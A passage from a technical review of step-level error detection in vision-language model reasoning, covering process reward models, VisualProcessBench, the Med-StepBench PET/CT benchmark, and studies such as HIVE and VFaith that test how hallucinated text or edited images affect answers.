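| 4. Removing the blue cups leaves four | No | 0 of 16: incorrect | 0 of 16: incorrect |
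| 5. Three stand upright | No | 0 of 16: incorrect | 0 of 16: incorrect |

If every continuation keeps the miscount, all five steps are labeled incorrect, including two true observations and two valid inferences. EngJudge's strict chain gave the same result. If a few continuations recount the cups, the original mistake is labeled correct and only the inherited errors are labeled incorrect. A PRM trained on such labels would learn to mark the subtraction as wrong instead of the miscount.

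A solution can also reach the right answer without correcting a wrong step. *RelPRM* (Gui, Chen and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a step that reverses the direction of an arrow in a diagram. If the later reasoning doesn't use the arrow, the answer can still be right. Multiple-choice questions make this problem worse because, with four options, 16 random guesses include at least one right answer 99% of the time.

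In the lucky chain, continuations from "there are six cups" will mostly fail. Once the chain also claims that two cups have fallen, the errors cancel and most continuations will reach the right answer, so the second false observation would count as correct. The labels also don't reflect the order of steps, because a true conclusion that comes too early, as in variant C, still leads to the right answer.

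VisualPRM's score on VisualProcessBench fell from 62.0 to 60.2 when a step needed at least five successful continuations to count as correct. One possible reason is that sound steps on hard questions also have few successful continuations, so a stricter rule mislabels more of them.

Wang and colleagues also tried labelling each step by how much it changed the success rate. In principle, this suits variant A better, since the rate drops at step 1 and then stays at zero. But the score was only 55.0. They blame noisy labels, which is plausible. If the true success rate is one half, the success counts from two sets of 16 attempts typically differ by about three by chance.

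### Human labels

VisualProcessBench has 2,866 chains with 26,950 labelled steps. The questions come from five existing benchmarks, mostly on mathematics, and four VLMs generated the chains. People with at least a university degree labelled 16,585 steps correct, 7,691 incorrect and 2,674 neutral. Neutral steps contain no reasoning or new information and do not count towards the score.

Thirteen people labeled the steps in three days, about 690 steps per person per day. Wang and colleagues reviewed about 10% of the samples and sent batches with errors back, but some errors seem to remain. In one printed example, the task is to find the range of a list of sales figures. The chain correctly subtracts 81 from 97 and answers 16, but every step after the neutral introduction has the label "incorrect".

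The printed examples also suggest that when a step inherited an earlier error, the annotators judged whether the step's own statement was true. In one example, a model picks the wrong two numbers to add, and the annotators marked the sum "54 + 32 = 86" correct. In another, a model misreads where a curve crosses the axis, and they marked a later step that repeats the misread values incorrect. By that standard, step 4 of variant A would be correct when written as "6 − 2 = 4" and incorrect when written as "four cups are left".

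The metric is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores on correct and incorrect steps, so a judge that accepts nearly everything scores poorly. InternVL2.5-8B had an F1 of 76.8 on correct steps but only 19.2 on incorrect ones, for a macro F1 of 48.0. A judge that accepted every step would get 40.6. VisualPRM scored 62.0, close to Gemini 2.0 Flash (62.3) and slightly above GPT-4o (60.3).

VisualPRM is much better at checking calculations than at checking visual relations. For each of 100 VisualProcessBench questions, Gui and colleagues wrote a correct and a false version of one calculation and of one visual relation. VisualPRM scored the correct version higher for 95% of the calculations but only 64% of the relations. In one triangle problem, changing a result from 10 to 11 lowered the score from 0.818 to 0.037, while wrongly calling a side "opposite" instead of "adjacent" raised it from 0.924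 to 0.963.

*TIM-PRM* (2025) reports similar evidence from a manual review of 57 steps that VisualPRM misjudged. In 20 of them, VisualPRM had accepted a false description of the image. The review also found that VisualPRM gave low scores to some valid first steps on hard questions, probably because sampling had given such steps low scores in training.

### The first error and every error

In VisualProcessBench, a checker has to find every wrong step, while some earlier benchmarks, including ProcessBench, require only the first. VisualProcessBench covers every step because newer models sometimes notice a mistake and correct it. If a chain says "six cups" and later "wait, there are five", a checker that stops at the first error never examines the sound reasoning after the correction.

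The two tasks reward different behaviour. In variant A, a checker that looks for only the first error has to report step 1 and can ignore whether steps 4 and 5 are wrong in their own right. A checker that looks for every error has to judge steps 4 and 5, and it must also accept steps 2 and 3. A checker that rejected every step from the first error onwards would still identify the first error correctly, but its precision on the full task would be 60% if steps 1, 4 and 5 were the wrong ones.

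Training VisualPRM on every step, instead of stopping at the first incorrect one, raised its score only from 61.6 to 62.0. The gain may be small because labels after the first incorrect step add little information. Once all 16 continuations from one step fail, those from later steps usually fail too.

### Choosing among several answers

Wang and colleagues built VisualPRM mainly to pick the best of several answers. A VLM writes eight chains for a question, VisualPRM averages the step scores of each, and the chain with the highest average supplies the answer. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks, in percent.

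| VLM | One answer | Best of eight by VisualPRM |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 29.5 | 37.5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 32.8 | 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.4 | 45.1 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 46.0 | 51.9 |

Much of this gain comes from having eight attempts. For InternVL2.5-8B, taking the most common of the eight answers gave 38.8%, and an outcome reward model, which scores whole answers, gave 39.7% after training on nearly the same data. Scoring steps added 1.5 points over scoring whole answers, and this advantage grew to 4.3 points with 128 attempts. In *ViLBench*, Tu, Feng and colleagues tested general VLMs as scorers of both steps and whole answers, and found that neither method was consistently better.

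Labels from sampled continuations suit this use because the goal is to choose a chain that ends in the right answer. A PRM can be good at choosing answers and still score a false description of the image as correct, if the description doesn't lead to a wrong answer.

### Separating misreadings from bad inferences

Several successors from 2026 check perception separately. *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026) has a VLM describe what it sees, then gives the description to a reasoner that cannot see the image. If the reasoner solves the problem, the VLM gets a reward for perception. This isolates perception from the VLM's own reasoning, but the reward still depends on the answer the description leads to. The description "Six cups, two blue, two others fallen" would earn the reward, since the reasoner would also arrive at two.

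*Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (Min, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a model, Perceval, to quote the exact words in a chain that misdescribe the image. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the training annotations. When Perceval finds an error, the VLM regenerates the chain from that point, much as in Uppaal and colleagues' repair loop. On V*, a test of finding small objects in large photographs, up to 16 rounds of this reached 89.5% accuracy, compared with 85.9% for a majority vote among 16 answers. V* has only 191 images, so the difference is seven questions.

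EVPV-PRM, from Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Score*, separates an unreliable observation from a faulty inference:

1. The VLM states which visual fact, if any, each step relies on.
2. A second model extracts a list of facts from the image, such as lengths and how shapes connect.
3. A program compares the two lists and calculates one reliability value for the whole chain.
4. If reliability is low, the scores of steps that rely on the image move towards 0, which is neutral on a scale from −1 to 1. The other steps keep their scores.

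In variant A, "six cups" would conflict with the extracted facts. The scores of steps 1, 2 and 3 would all move towards neutral, although only step 1 is false. Wang, Guan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest separate reliability values for each step. They also note that the VLM may not declare that a step relies on the image.

EVPV-PRM scored 67.46 on VisualProcessBench, but the reliability value probably did not contribute. A step passes if its score is above 0, and multiplying the score by a positive reliability value cannot change its sign. The extracted facts seem to have raised the result, which fell to 62.11 without them. Supplying the facts to general-purpose judges also helped, raising Qwen3-VL-235B from 58.51 to 65.45 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 67.13 to 68.64. The reliability value can still affect which of several answers is chosen, because that choice depends on the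 size of the scores.

RelPRM changes the labels so that a valid calculation based on an earlier false claim can count as correct, and its data records where the error began. This is similar to the separate label that Mukherjee and colleagues use for inherited errors. To create the training data, Gui and colleagues had a program generate simple scenes and calculate whether each statement about them was true, which produced about 1.67 million step labels.

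Training also ties each score to the relevant part of the image. RelPRM trains on some scenes with the irrelevant objects faded out, and learns to score a statement the same way on the full image. It also trains on edited scenes. If moving a square makes "the circle is left of the square" false, that statement's score should fall, but the score of a statement about something else should stay the same.

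RelPRM, which is built on VisualPRM, scored 66.2 on VisualProcessBench, compared with 62.0 for VisualPRM. It correctly ranked 82 of the 100 pairs of visual relations, up from 64 with VisualPRM. The new labels alone raised the VisualProcessBench score by only 1.2 points, so most of the gain came from the extra training on evidence and edits. Final answers improved less, with 42.7% accuracy when RelPRM chose among eight answers from InternVL2.5-8B and 41.2% when VisualPRM did.

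### Scores after 2025

VRPRM (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2025; revised since first publication) has the highest VisualProcessBench score among these systems, at 69.18. It reads the complete chain and writes a short analysis before scoring any step, so it has access to later steps that an ordinary PRM does not. Without the analysis, its score falls to 65.47.

VRPRM still learns from sampled continuations, but it counts a step as incorrect only if at most 12.5% of them succeed and as correct only if at least 75% do, and it discards the steps in between. In the earlier table, the miscount with 2 successes out of 16 would count as incorrect, but so would the two true observations after it. A false step from which the model usually recovers would still count as correct.

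| Model | Trained to score steps? | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | No | 58.5 |
| VisualPRM | Yes | 62.0 |
| BayesianPRM | Yes | 62.2 |
| RelPRM | Yes | 66.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 67.1 |
| EVPV-PRM | Yes | 67.5 |
| VRPRM | Yes | 69.2 |

The best score has thus risen by about seven points since VisualPRM. But BayesianPRM, from *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), scores barely higher than VisualPRM, although it beat a standard PRM trained on the same data by 2.4 points.

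Small differences in the table mean little because test conditions vary. For example, GPT-4o-mini scores 57.9 in Wang and colleagues' original comparison and 53.6 in later ones. The general-purpose models in the table date from 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly matches the best trained PRMs, so newer general-purpose models may well surpass them.

VRPRM's gains are much larger when it chooses among eight answers. It raised InternVL2.5-8B's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 36.9% to 58.7%, while VisualPRM raised it to 43.0%. VRPRM is built on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a newer reasoning model, so it may partly be solving the problems itself and picking the chain whose answer matches its own. Better error detection may therefore not be the main reason for the improvement.

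Even a detector that scores 69 misses many errors. With this benchmark's mix of steps, a detector would score about 69 if it caught 60% of the incorrect steps and wrongly flagged 21% of the correct ones. More than 40% of its flags would be false alarms.

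## Detection at successive stages of reading a medical image: Med-StepBench

On VisualProcessBench, a detector gets one score for all the steps of a chain, so the score does not show whether errors become harder to catch as the reasoning moves from observations to conclusions. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Med-StepBench*, test this on cancer scans. Their benchmark, from May 2026, divides the reading of a scan into four stages:

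1. **Anatomical mapping:** which parts of the body the image shows
2. **Lesion identification:** whether there is an abnormality, and where
3. **Feature characterization:** the abnormality's size, exact position and other properties
4. **Diagnostic synthesis:** which disease the findings point to

At each stage, a VLM receives an image and one statement and judges whether they are consistent. It does not write its own reasoning chain.

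### The scans and the false statements

The benchmark uses 12,500 PET/CT scans from a hospital in Vietnam and their radiology reports. CT shows anatomy, and PET shows where the body takes up a radioactive tracer, which many tumours absorb more strongly than the tissue around them. Some models receive the scan as a three-dimensional volume, and others as three flat views with the PET signal laid over the CT.

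There are 1,011,847 pairs of an image and a statement, but 97% of them belong to stage 1. Stage 4 has only 6,012.

True statements come from the annotated scans and reports. Nguyen and colleagues make the false ones with a different method at each stage. The table shows these methods applied to an invented patient with a lung tumour. SUV (standardized uptake value) is the concentration of tracer, adjusted for the dose and the patient's weight.

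| Stage | True statement | False statement | How it becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lungs are visible. | The bladder is visible. | Names an organ from another body region |
| 2 | There is a lesion in the right lung. | The lungs are normal. | Denies the abnormality or claims a different one |
| 3 | The lesion has an SUV of 9. | The lesion has an SUV of 2. | Replaces a property with a very different value |
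| 4 | The findings suggest lung cancer. | The findings suggest lymphoma. | Names an entirely different disease |

Clinicians verified the annotations behind the statements. GPT-4o translated the Vietnamese text into English, and licensed physicians checked the translation. Three of the paper's authors work at a military hospital in Vietnam and one at Hanoi Medical University, but Nguyen and colleagues do not state how many clinicians took part or how often they agreed with one another.

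The false statements probably vary in difficulty. A model can reject "the bladder is visible" just by recognising that the image shows a chest, but to reject an SUV of 2 it has to estimate a quantity that may not be readable from a coloured overlay.

### Scores at each stage

Nguyen and colleagues tested six general VLMs, three medical VLMs for 2D images and two medical VLMs for 3D volumes. The table shows F1 scores for nine of these eleven models on the English statements, when the models were given no additional information.

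| Model | Type | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | General | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| LLaVA-Med | Medical, 2D | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Med-Flamingo | Medical, 2D | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
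| MedM-VL 2D | Medical, 2D | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| MedM-VL 3D | Medical, 3D | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| M3D | Medical, 3D | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.57 |

All eleven models scored lower at stage 4 than at stage 1. The average F1 fell from 0.78 at stage 1 to 0.65 at stage 2 and 0.57 at stage 3, then rose to 0.61 at stage 4. Medical training gave no overall advantage, and the best general models beat every medical model at every stage.

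The published scores probably come from a sample smaller than the full benchmark, with about as many true statements as false ones. In the full benchmark, about 71% of the statements are false at stage 1, 67% at stage 2 and 50% at the last two stages. If 71% of the stage 1 test statements had been false, any model that caught 90% of the false statements would have had an F1 of at least 0.78, even if it also flagged every true one. MedM-VL 3D caught 90% at stage 1 in Vietnamese, but its F1 was 0.63.

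With equal numbers, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67. At stage 4, only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat that. Since F1 rewards flagging so generously, accuracy is more informative here, and it follows from the published figures:

false alarm rate = 2 × recall / F1 − 1 − recall

accuracy = (recall + 1 − false alarm rate) / 2

At stage 4, GPT-4o has a recall of 0.65 and an F1 of 0.71, which means it flags about 18% of the true statements and has an accuracy of about 73%. The next table gives the estimated accuracy of five models in percent, where guessing would score 50.

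| Model | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72 | 62 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 73 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68 | 59 | 63 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64 | 47 | 63 |
| Med-Flamingo | 64 | 52 | 53 |

By this estimate, all eleven models did at least as well at stage 4 as at stage 3. Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 was lower at stage 4 mostly because it flagged fewer statements of either kind. Judging a lesion's properties seems harder than judging the diagnosis, at least with these false statements.

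Nguyen and colleagues also call stage 3 a bottleneck, especially for models built for 3D scans or PET/CT, and attribute it to poor grounding in fine details and quantities. Some of the difficulty may instead come from how the images are displayed. When Qwen3-VL-4B received the PET and CT images separately, its F1 at stage 3 was 0.20, compared with 0.62 when they were overlaid. At stage 4, its F1 was almost the same with either display (0.64 and 0.62).

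### The same images in English and Vietnamese

Seven of the models also judged the Vietnamese statements, with the same images and labels, so any difference in results should come from the language or the translation, apart from some randomness in the models' answers.

For the five general models in this comparison, F1 in English and Vietnamese never differed by more than 0.05 at any stage. GPT-4o's scores were almost identical in the two languages. The two MedM-VL models showed larger differences, but English was not always better. At stage 4, the 3D version scored 0.59 in English and 0.39 in Vietnamese, while at stage 3 the 2D version scored 0.40 in English and 0.53 in Vietnamese.

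Nguyen and colleagues describe the Vietnamese results as less stable, particularly at stage 3. At that stage, GPT-4o's recall of false statements was 85% in English and 96% in Vietnamese, but its F1 hardly changed (0.69 and 0.70) because it also flagged more true statements in Vietnamese. So the language affected how readily the model flagged statements more than how well it told true from false.

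### Supplying earlier findings and outside knowledge

If later stages are hard because a model has missed something earlier, supplying the correct earlier finding should help. Nguyen and colleagues tried this by adding the true statement from the previous stage to the prompt. At stage 3, for example, the prompt would include the finding that there is a lesion in the right lung before the model judged the lesion's SUV. They also tried adding outside knowledge from other patients' scans and reports or from medical documents. The table shows the F1 for two models on the English statements.

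| Model | Added information | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Previous finding | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Outside knowledge | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Both | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | None | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Previous finding | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
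| Qwen3-VL-4B | Outside knowledge | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Both | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The previous finding clearly helped Qwen3-VL-4B with the diagnosis but made Gemini 2.5 Flash considerably worse at stages 2 and 3. Some of the gains also do not reflect better detection. With both kinds of information, each model's F1 at stage 4 rose by 0.04, but its estimated accuracy fell, from 63% to 59% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 63% to 58% for Qwen3-VL-4B, because both models flagged more statements, including true ones. Nguyen and colleagues recognise this trade-off and conclude that added knowledge mainly redistributes errors.

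This is only weak evidence against missing findings as the main cause of the difficulty, because one sentence about a lesion's location doesn't describe its uptake, and the diagnosis may depend on several lesions.

Another experiment added a plausible but wrong explanation to the statement. Explanations written by clinicians lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall from 0.88 to 0.70 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.96 to 0.74. Explanations written by a language model slightly raised both. Nguyen and colleagues infer that text that reads like a real report leads the models to ignore the image.

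That may be right, but both Gemini models made little use of the image even without an explanation. Their precision was 0.50, so if half the statements were false, they flagged true and false statements equally often, which is no better than guessing. In that case, the fall in recall mostly means that the models flagged fewer statements when a clinician had written the explanation. Clinicians' explanations are not always the more persuasive, since Med-Flamingo's recall fell most with the language model's explanations, from 0.84 to 0.24.

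### Does the benchmark measure accumulated error?

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that hallucinations "propagated differently across reasoning stages", but their experiments cannot show this because they test each stage independently. If a model accepts "the lungs are normal" at stage 2, that answer is not passed on to stage 3. Even in the knowledge experiment, the previous finding is always the correct statement, not the model's own answer. The benchmark is in effect a set-based check with the statements sorted by type.

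Errors very probably accumulate when a model writes its own chain. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) describes a likely mechanism, in which a model puts what it sees into words and then relies increasingly on those words instead of the image. *Breaking Failure Cascades* examined the first invalid step in 300 failed chains about medical images. Early errors were typically false visual premises that corrupted the steps built on them, while late errors rarely spread. The second finding is almost guaranteed, though, because a late error has few steps left to affect.

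Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *CheXpercept*, designed a test on chest X-rays that does link its stages. A model says whether a lesion is present, judges whether an outline of it needs major revision, corrects the outline, and reports properties such as location and severity. There are two ways of scoring:

- **End-to-end:** after one wrong answer, all later answers in the sequence count as wrong.
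- **Oracle-passed:** the correct answer replaces any wrong one in the conversation before the next question.

A gap between the two scores does not prove that earlier errors cause later ones. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly at every stage, regardless of its earlier answers. Its oracle-passed score at stage 4 is 80%, but its end-to-end score is 0.8⁴, or 41%, only because that score requires all four answers to be correct. To measure the spread of errors directly, one could leave the wrong answers in the conversation, score each later answer separately, and compare the result with the oracle-passed score.

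Choi and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are much newer than the models in Med-StepBench. Most detected lesions adequately, but accuracy fell sharply at the later stages. Judging an outline requires a closer look at the image rather than a longer deduction, so accuracy can decline across stages even if the later ones require no more reasoning.

### Why later stages are harder

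In Med-StepBench, a diagnosis may require more inference or medical knowledge than naming an organ, or it may depend on correct findings from the earlier stages. All three factors change from stage 1 to stage 4, as does the method of making false statements, so the scores do not isolate the effect of any one of them.

*ClinHallu* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes for 7,031 medical questions. Each model describes the image, then writes the relevant medical knowledge, then its reasoning. To identify the type of an MRI scan, for instance, it might write that fluid looks bright, then that fluid is bright in one type and dark in another, and conclude that the scan is the first type. The researchers then replace one or both of the first two parts with reference text and have the model continue.

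When the models were given correct observations and knowledge, their final reasoning rarely contained hallucinations. A judge model, which agreed with two medically trained evaluators about 90% of the time, found hallucinations in 2.3% of Gemini 3 Flash's final reasoning and 7.8% of Qwen3-VL-8B's. For visual recognition, the rates were 25.8% and 60.5%.

Whether observations or knowledge mattered more depended on the questions. The table shows the average percentage-point gain in answer accuracy across 11 models for two of the four source datasets.

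| Dataset | Correct observations | Correct knowledge | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 15.5 | 4.6 | 20.0 |
| MedXpertQA | 13.8 | 33.4 | 43.4 |

These gains are probably larger than better knowledge alone would produce, because a reference text that states exactly the relevant rule also hints at the answer. Some reference texts may also contain false observations, since another VLM wrote them and the automatic filter checked only their format and whether they supported the correct answer. Still, the results make it doubtful that inference alone explains the low scores on diagnoses in Med-StepBench.

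There is also evidence that better perception improves diagnosis. In *Unveiling and Bridging the Functional Perception Gap in MLLMs*, Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of PET scans without CT. Its five levels run from identifying the tracer to diagnosing the disease. They trained four small models on only the first four levels, then tested them on diagnosis with patients who were not in the training data.

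| Model | Untrained, direct answer | Untrained, with chain | Trained, direct answer | Trained, with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 33.6 | 33.6 | 41.8 | 48.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 32.5 | 34.0 | 37.6 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.8 | 31.6 | 35.0 | 41.4 |
| Lingshu-7B | 21.2 | 20.6 | 23.8 | 35.9 |

Writing a reasoning chain hardly changed the models' accuracy before training but raised it by 6 to 12 points afterward. We would expect this if the later steps depend on correct observations. The training may also have made the models more familiar with PET images in general, and Ye and colleagues did not compare it with an equal amount of other PET training.

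A task's position in the sequence is a poor guide to its difficulty. Across 19 untrained models, average accuracy was 62.9% for identifying the tracer (level 1) and 15.4% for judging image quality (level 2). Every one of those models scored above 15.4% on diagnosis (level 5).

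## Changing the image or an early claim: HIVE, VFaith and SPD-Faith Bench

A model asked how many cups in a photograph are upright can wrongly write "there are six cups" in its reasoning and still answer correctly, because it read the number of upright cups directly from the photograph. It can also guess "two" and then write five true steps that lead to that answer. Comparing the steps with the image catches the false count in the first case and finds no error in the second, but it doesn't show where the answer came from in either case.

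Visual faithfulness means only that a reasoning chain agrees with the image, while process faithfulness means that it agrees with the process that produced the answer. *SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between "perceptual" unfaithfulness, such as describing objects that are not there, and "behavioral" unfaithfulness, where the written reasoning does not match how the model decided.

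Researchers can test whether something affected an answer by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes too. Measuring which errors occur together is easier, but the results are harder to interpret.

### Hallucinations in the reasoning and in the answer

In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026) had R1-Onevision, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, describe images in detail. They used the CHAIR metric to measure the rate of hallucinated objects separately in the model's reasoning and in its final description. The two rates had a correlation above 0.96 across images.

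They also separated ordinary reasoning steps from associative ones, which they call "divergent thinking". For the cups photograph, an associative step might be "this looks like a party, so there are probably plates too". GPT-5 proposed the labels and three annotators checked them. Associative steps had about five times the hallucination rate of ordinary steps. The labels may not be independent of this result, since a step that speculates about unseen things looks associative and is also likely to be false. Still, the finding suggests checking associative steps first.

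Ma and colleagues conclude that hallucinations start in the reasoning and spread to the answer. That may be right, but other explanations would produce the same correlation:

- **A shared cause:** Suppose a model hallucinates 10% of objects in clear photographs and 50% in cluttered ones, both when it reasons and when it answers. The two rates would rise and fall together even if someone deleted the reasoning before the model answered.
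- **The reverse direction:** The model may settle on an answer early and then write steps that fit it.

The task also makes a high correlation likely, because the reasoning and the answer both describe the same picture.

As further evidence, Ma and colleagues measured the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier part of the input and output contributes to the next word. Excluding attention to the instructions, the model gave less than 4% of its attention to the image while writing the answer, and most of the rest to its reasoning. Errors in the reasoning could therefore easily reach the answer. But the model's internal vectors for the reasoning text can also carry information from the image that the words don't state, so attention to the sentence "there are six cups" does not prove that the model relied on the number six.

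### Reasoning models and their base models

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built on. The reasoning models did worse overall on five benchmarks that emphasise perception, at both 3 and 7 billion parameters. In one example, a reasoning model counted three people in a picture of four.

This comparison doesn't show that the written steps caused the errors either. The extra training changed the models' weights, so a reasoning model may process the image differently from its base model before it generates any text.

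Liu and colleagues also varied the length of the reasoning in five models. They capped the number of words, prompted the model to continue by adding "Wait", or shifted its internal vectors towards those typical of long chains. Accuracy generally rose with length and then fell, peaking at shorter lengths for perception tasks than for mathematics. These interventions change the whole chain, so they don't isolate the effect of any one false step.

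In one condition, the reasoning was empty, and accuracy fell on both perception and reasoning tasks. This suggests that false steps are not the main cause of perception errors, since removing every step should then have helped. The result is not decisive, because these models learned to answer after reasoning and an empty chain may disrupt them in other ways.

To summarise the trade-off, Liu and colleagues plot perception accuracy against reasoning accuracy at different lengths and calculate the area under the curve, which they call RH-AUC. They rescale both accuracies to run from 0 to 1, so a high score doesn't guarantee a good model. ThinkLite-VL-7B answered 63.3% of perception questions and 50.4% of reasoning questions correctly, compared with 52.8% and 45.6% for Ocean-R1-3B, but its RH-AUC was slightly lower (0.52 against 0.53).

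### HIVE: supplying a hallucinated caption

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HIVE*, tested what happens after a false description enters a model's input. Their experiment has three stages:

1. **Generation:** A model writes several captions for the same image, all with the same prompt and settings.
2. **Sorting:** Three automatic checks vote on whether each caption is faithful or hallucinated. Images with a caption of each kind go on to the next stage.
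3. **Answering:** A VLM answers a yes-or-no question about the image, once with the faithful caption and once with the hallucinated one.

The table shows how many percentage points accuracy gained or lost when the hallucinated caption replaced the faithful one.

| Images | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen-VL-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes (GQA) | +2.9 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.0 |
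| Robot grasping (Dex-Net) | +2.5 | +0.4 | +1.3 | +2.6 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | +11.8 | +6.8 | +0.7 | +16.9 |
| Tomato leaves (PlantVillage) | +14.7 | +17.2 | +8.3 | +9.8 |

Hallucinated captions led to better answers in 14 of the 16 comparisons. In one example, a faithful caption described a skin lesion as asymmetric with irregular borders, and the model wrongly called it malignant. The hallucinated caption mentioned blood vessels that were not visible, which led the model to the correct diagnosis, a harmless type of growth.

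He and colleagues suggest that speculative details help when the visible evidence is incomplete. A simpler explanation is that some of these captions contain a useful guess. The tomato task is to tell early blight from late blight. A caption that goes beyond the visible marks and hints at late blight may fail a factual check, but if the hint is right, it nearly reveals the answer. Some "hallucinated" captions are also probably true, since the sorting agreed with human labels on only about 84% of 180 captions.

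The large gains appear only on the two specialist datasets, and they vary with temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. At the four temperatures tested, GPT-4o's score on the tomato images changed by +2.3, −4.5, +14.7 and +1.5 points. The main results use the temperature that gave +14.7. The effect also varies with model size, in no obvious pattern. Among three Qwen2.5-VL models, hallucinated captions raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score by 9.4 points but lowered the 7-billion and 72-billion models' scores by 6.2 and 4.9 points.

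It is also unclear whether the hallucinated captions helped or the faithful ones did harm, because the main results include no scores for the image without a caption. When He and colleagues sorted the captions at random, accuracy on the tomato images was 73.6% for one group and 74.8% for the other. With faithful captions, all four models scored lower, from 55.3% to 67.8%. So part of the gap may come from faithful captions that were unusually unhelpful.

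He and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to changing a single claim. They took questions that a model answered correctly only with the hallucinated caption, and replaced the key hallucinated words with a neutral placeholder. Accuracy, which had been almost 100% because of how they chose the questions, fell to 70% for the tomato images, 38% for skin lesions and 36% for robot grasping.

This is fairly good evidence that the models used the false words. The size of the effect is less certain, because some of the selected answers were probably lucky and would often have been wrong on a second attempt even with the caption intact. Masking the same number of other words would have provided a baseline.

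HIVE therefore shows that false text can affect an answer, though not always harmfully. But that text is a caption supplied before the model begins, and it may affect the model differently from a claim the model makes halfway through its own chain.

### The position of the first hallucination

He and colleagues also grouped answers by whether the first hallucination in the model's own reasoning came early, in the middle, late or not at all. The table gives each group's accuracy in percent. In the molecule task, which uses text only, the model has to judge whether a substance can pass from the blood into the brain.

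| Task | Model | None | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | GPT-4o | 65.2 | 88.3 | 50.0 | 73.5 |
| Molecules | Claude 3 Sonnet | 52.9 | 74.4 | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Skin lesions | GPT-4o | 78.5 | 92.2 | 82.7 | 83.8 |
| Skin lesions | Claude 3 Sonnet | 80.1 | 84.0 | 90.2 | 96.4 |

He and colleagues conclude that early hallucinations tend to go with larger gains. That holds for GPT-4o, but for Claude 3 Sonnet early hallucinations go with the smallest gains. Both models date from the first half of 2024, so even a consistent pattern would be a weak guide to current models.

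This analysis has bigger problems. It compares groups rather than testing an intervention, and He and colleagues do not give the group sizes. Its figures also conflict with the main experiment. Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on skin lesions is at least 80% in every group, but its overall accuracy on that dataset in the main experiment was 54.2% with faithful captions and 61.0% with hallucinated ones. The position analysis must have used different questions or settings.

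Most importantly, the prompts instruct the models to answer yes or no and then give their reasoning. Neither model writes hidden reasoning before it replies. If the models followed the instructions, they answered before the first hallucination appeared, so the hallucination could not have caused the answer.

### VFaith: editing the evidence

Yu, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *VFaith*, changed the image instead of the text. They took questions from two existing benchmarks and had VLMs mark the visual cues that led to the correct answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro then proposed a small edit that would make another option correct, the image generator GPT-Image-1 made the edit, and people checked the results.

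One question is why the front of a train looks dirty. For the original photograph, the answer is that nobody has washed the train for some time. The edit adds streaks of water, which changes the answer to a rainstorm. Some edits are clearer, such as one that replaces the statue of Christ above Rio de Janeiro with the Statue of Liberty.

The benchmark has 664 such image pairs, going by its category counts. It also has 91 separate questions that test whether a model sees the edited details correctly. The table gives results for six models in percent.

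| Model | Original image | Edited image | Repeat ratio | Perception questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.0 | 82.8 | 86.4 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 75.6 | 87.0 | 36.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.6 | 72.9 | 72.9 | 37.4 |
| InternVL3-78B | 78.3 | 60.4 | 80.5 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 77.0 | 69.9 | 79.3 | 25.3 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 67.3 | 66.6 | 76.8 | 37.4 |

The repeat ratio covers only questions that a model answered correctly before the edit and wrongly after it:

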